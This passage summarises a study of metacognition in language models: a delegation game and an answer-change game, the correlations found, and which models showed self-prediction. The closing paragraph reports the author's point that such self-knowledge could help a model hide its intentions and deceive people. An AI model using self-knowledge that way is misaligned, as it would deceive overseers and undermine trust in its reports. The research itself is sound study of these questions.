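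Ackerman (2026), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested whether models use such information. He did not ask them how confident they were, because they could have learned a convincing reply from their training text. In his "Delegate Game", a model first sees how well a simulated teammate does on 50 questions. For each new question, it then chooses whether to answer or pass the question to the teammate. To do well, it has to delegate the questions it would get wrong itself.

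Ackerman compared these choices with the models' earlier performance, controlling for obvious signs of a question's difficulty. The remaining correlations were about 0.3 to 0.5 at best, and a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation. The models also relied heavily on how hard a question looked. That can work well on familiar material, but it fails when a question looks easy and the right answer has changed.

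In a second game, Ackerman told a model that its previous answer was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asked for a different one. A model that could predict its own behaviour would always avoid repeating itself. Most of the models that changed their answers more often could have done so without predicting their own behaviour, for example by choosing more randomly. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini gave results on both question sets that such strategies couldn't explain.

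The 17 models in these tests are well behind today's best. Newer models judged their own confidence better, so current systems may have more self-knowledge than these results suggest. Ackerman points out that this ability could also help a model hide its intentions and deceive people. Better self-knowledge would give a filter better scores and let it accept more answers at the same error rate, but it would not ensure that the model reports what it knows.
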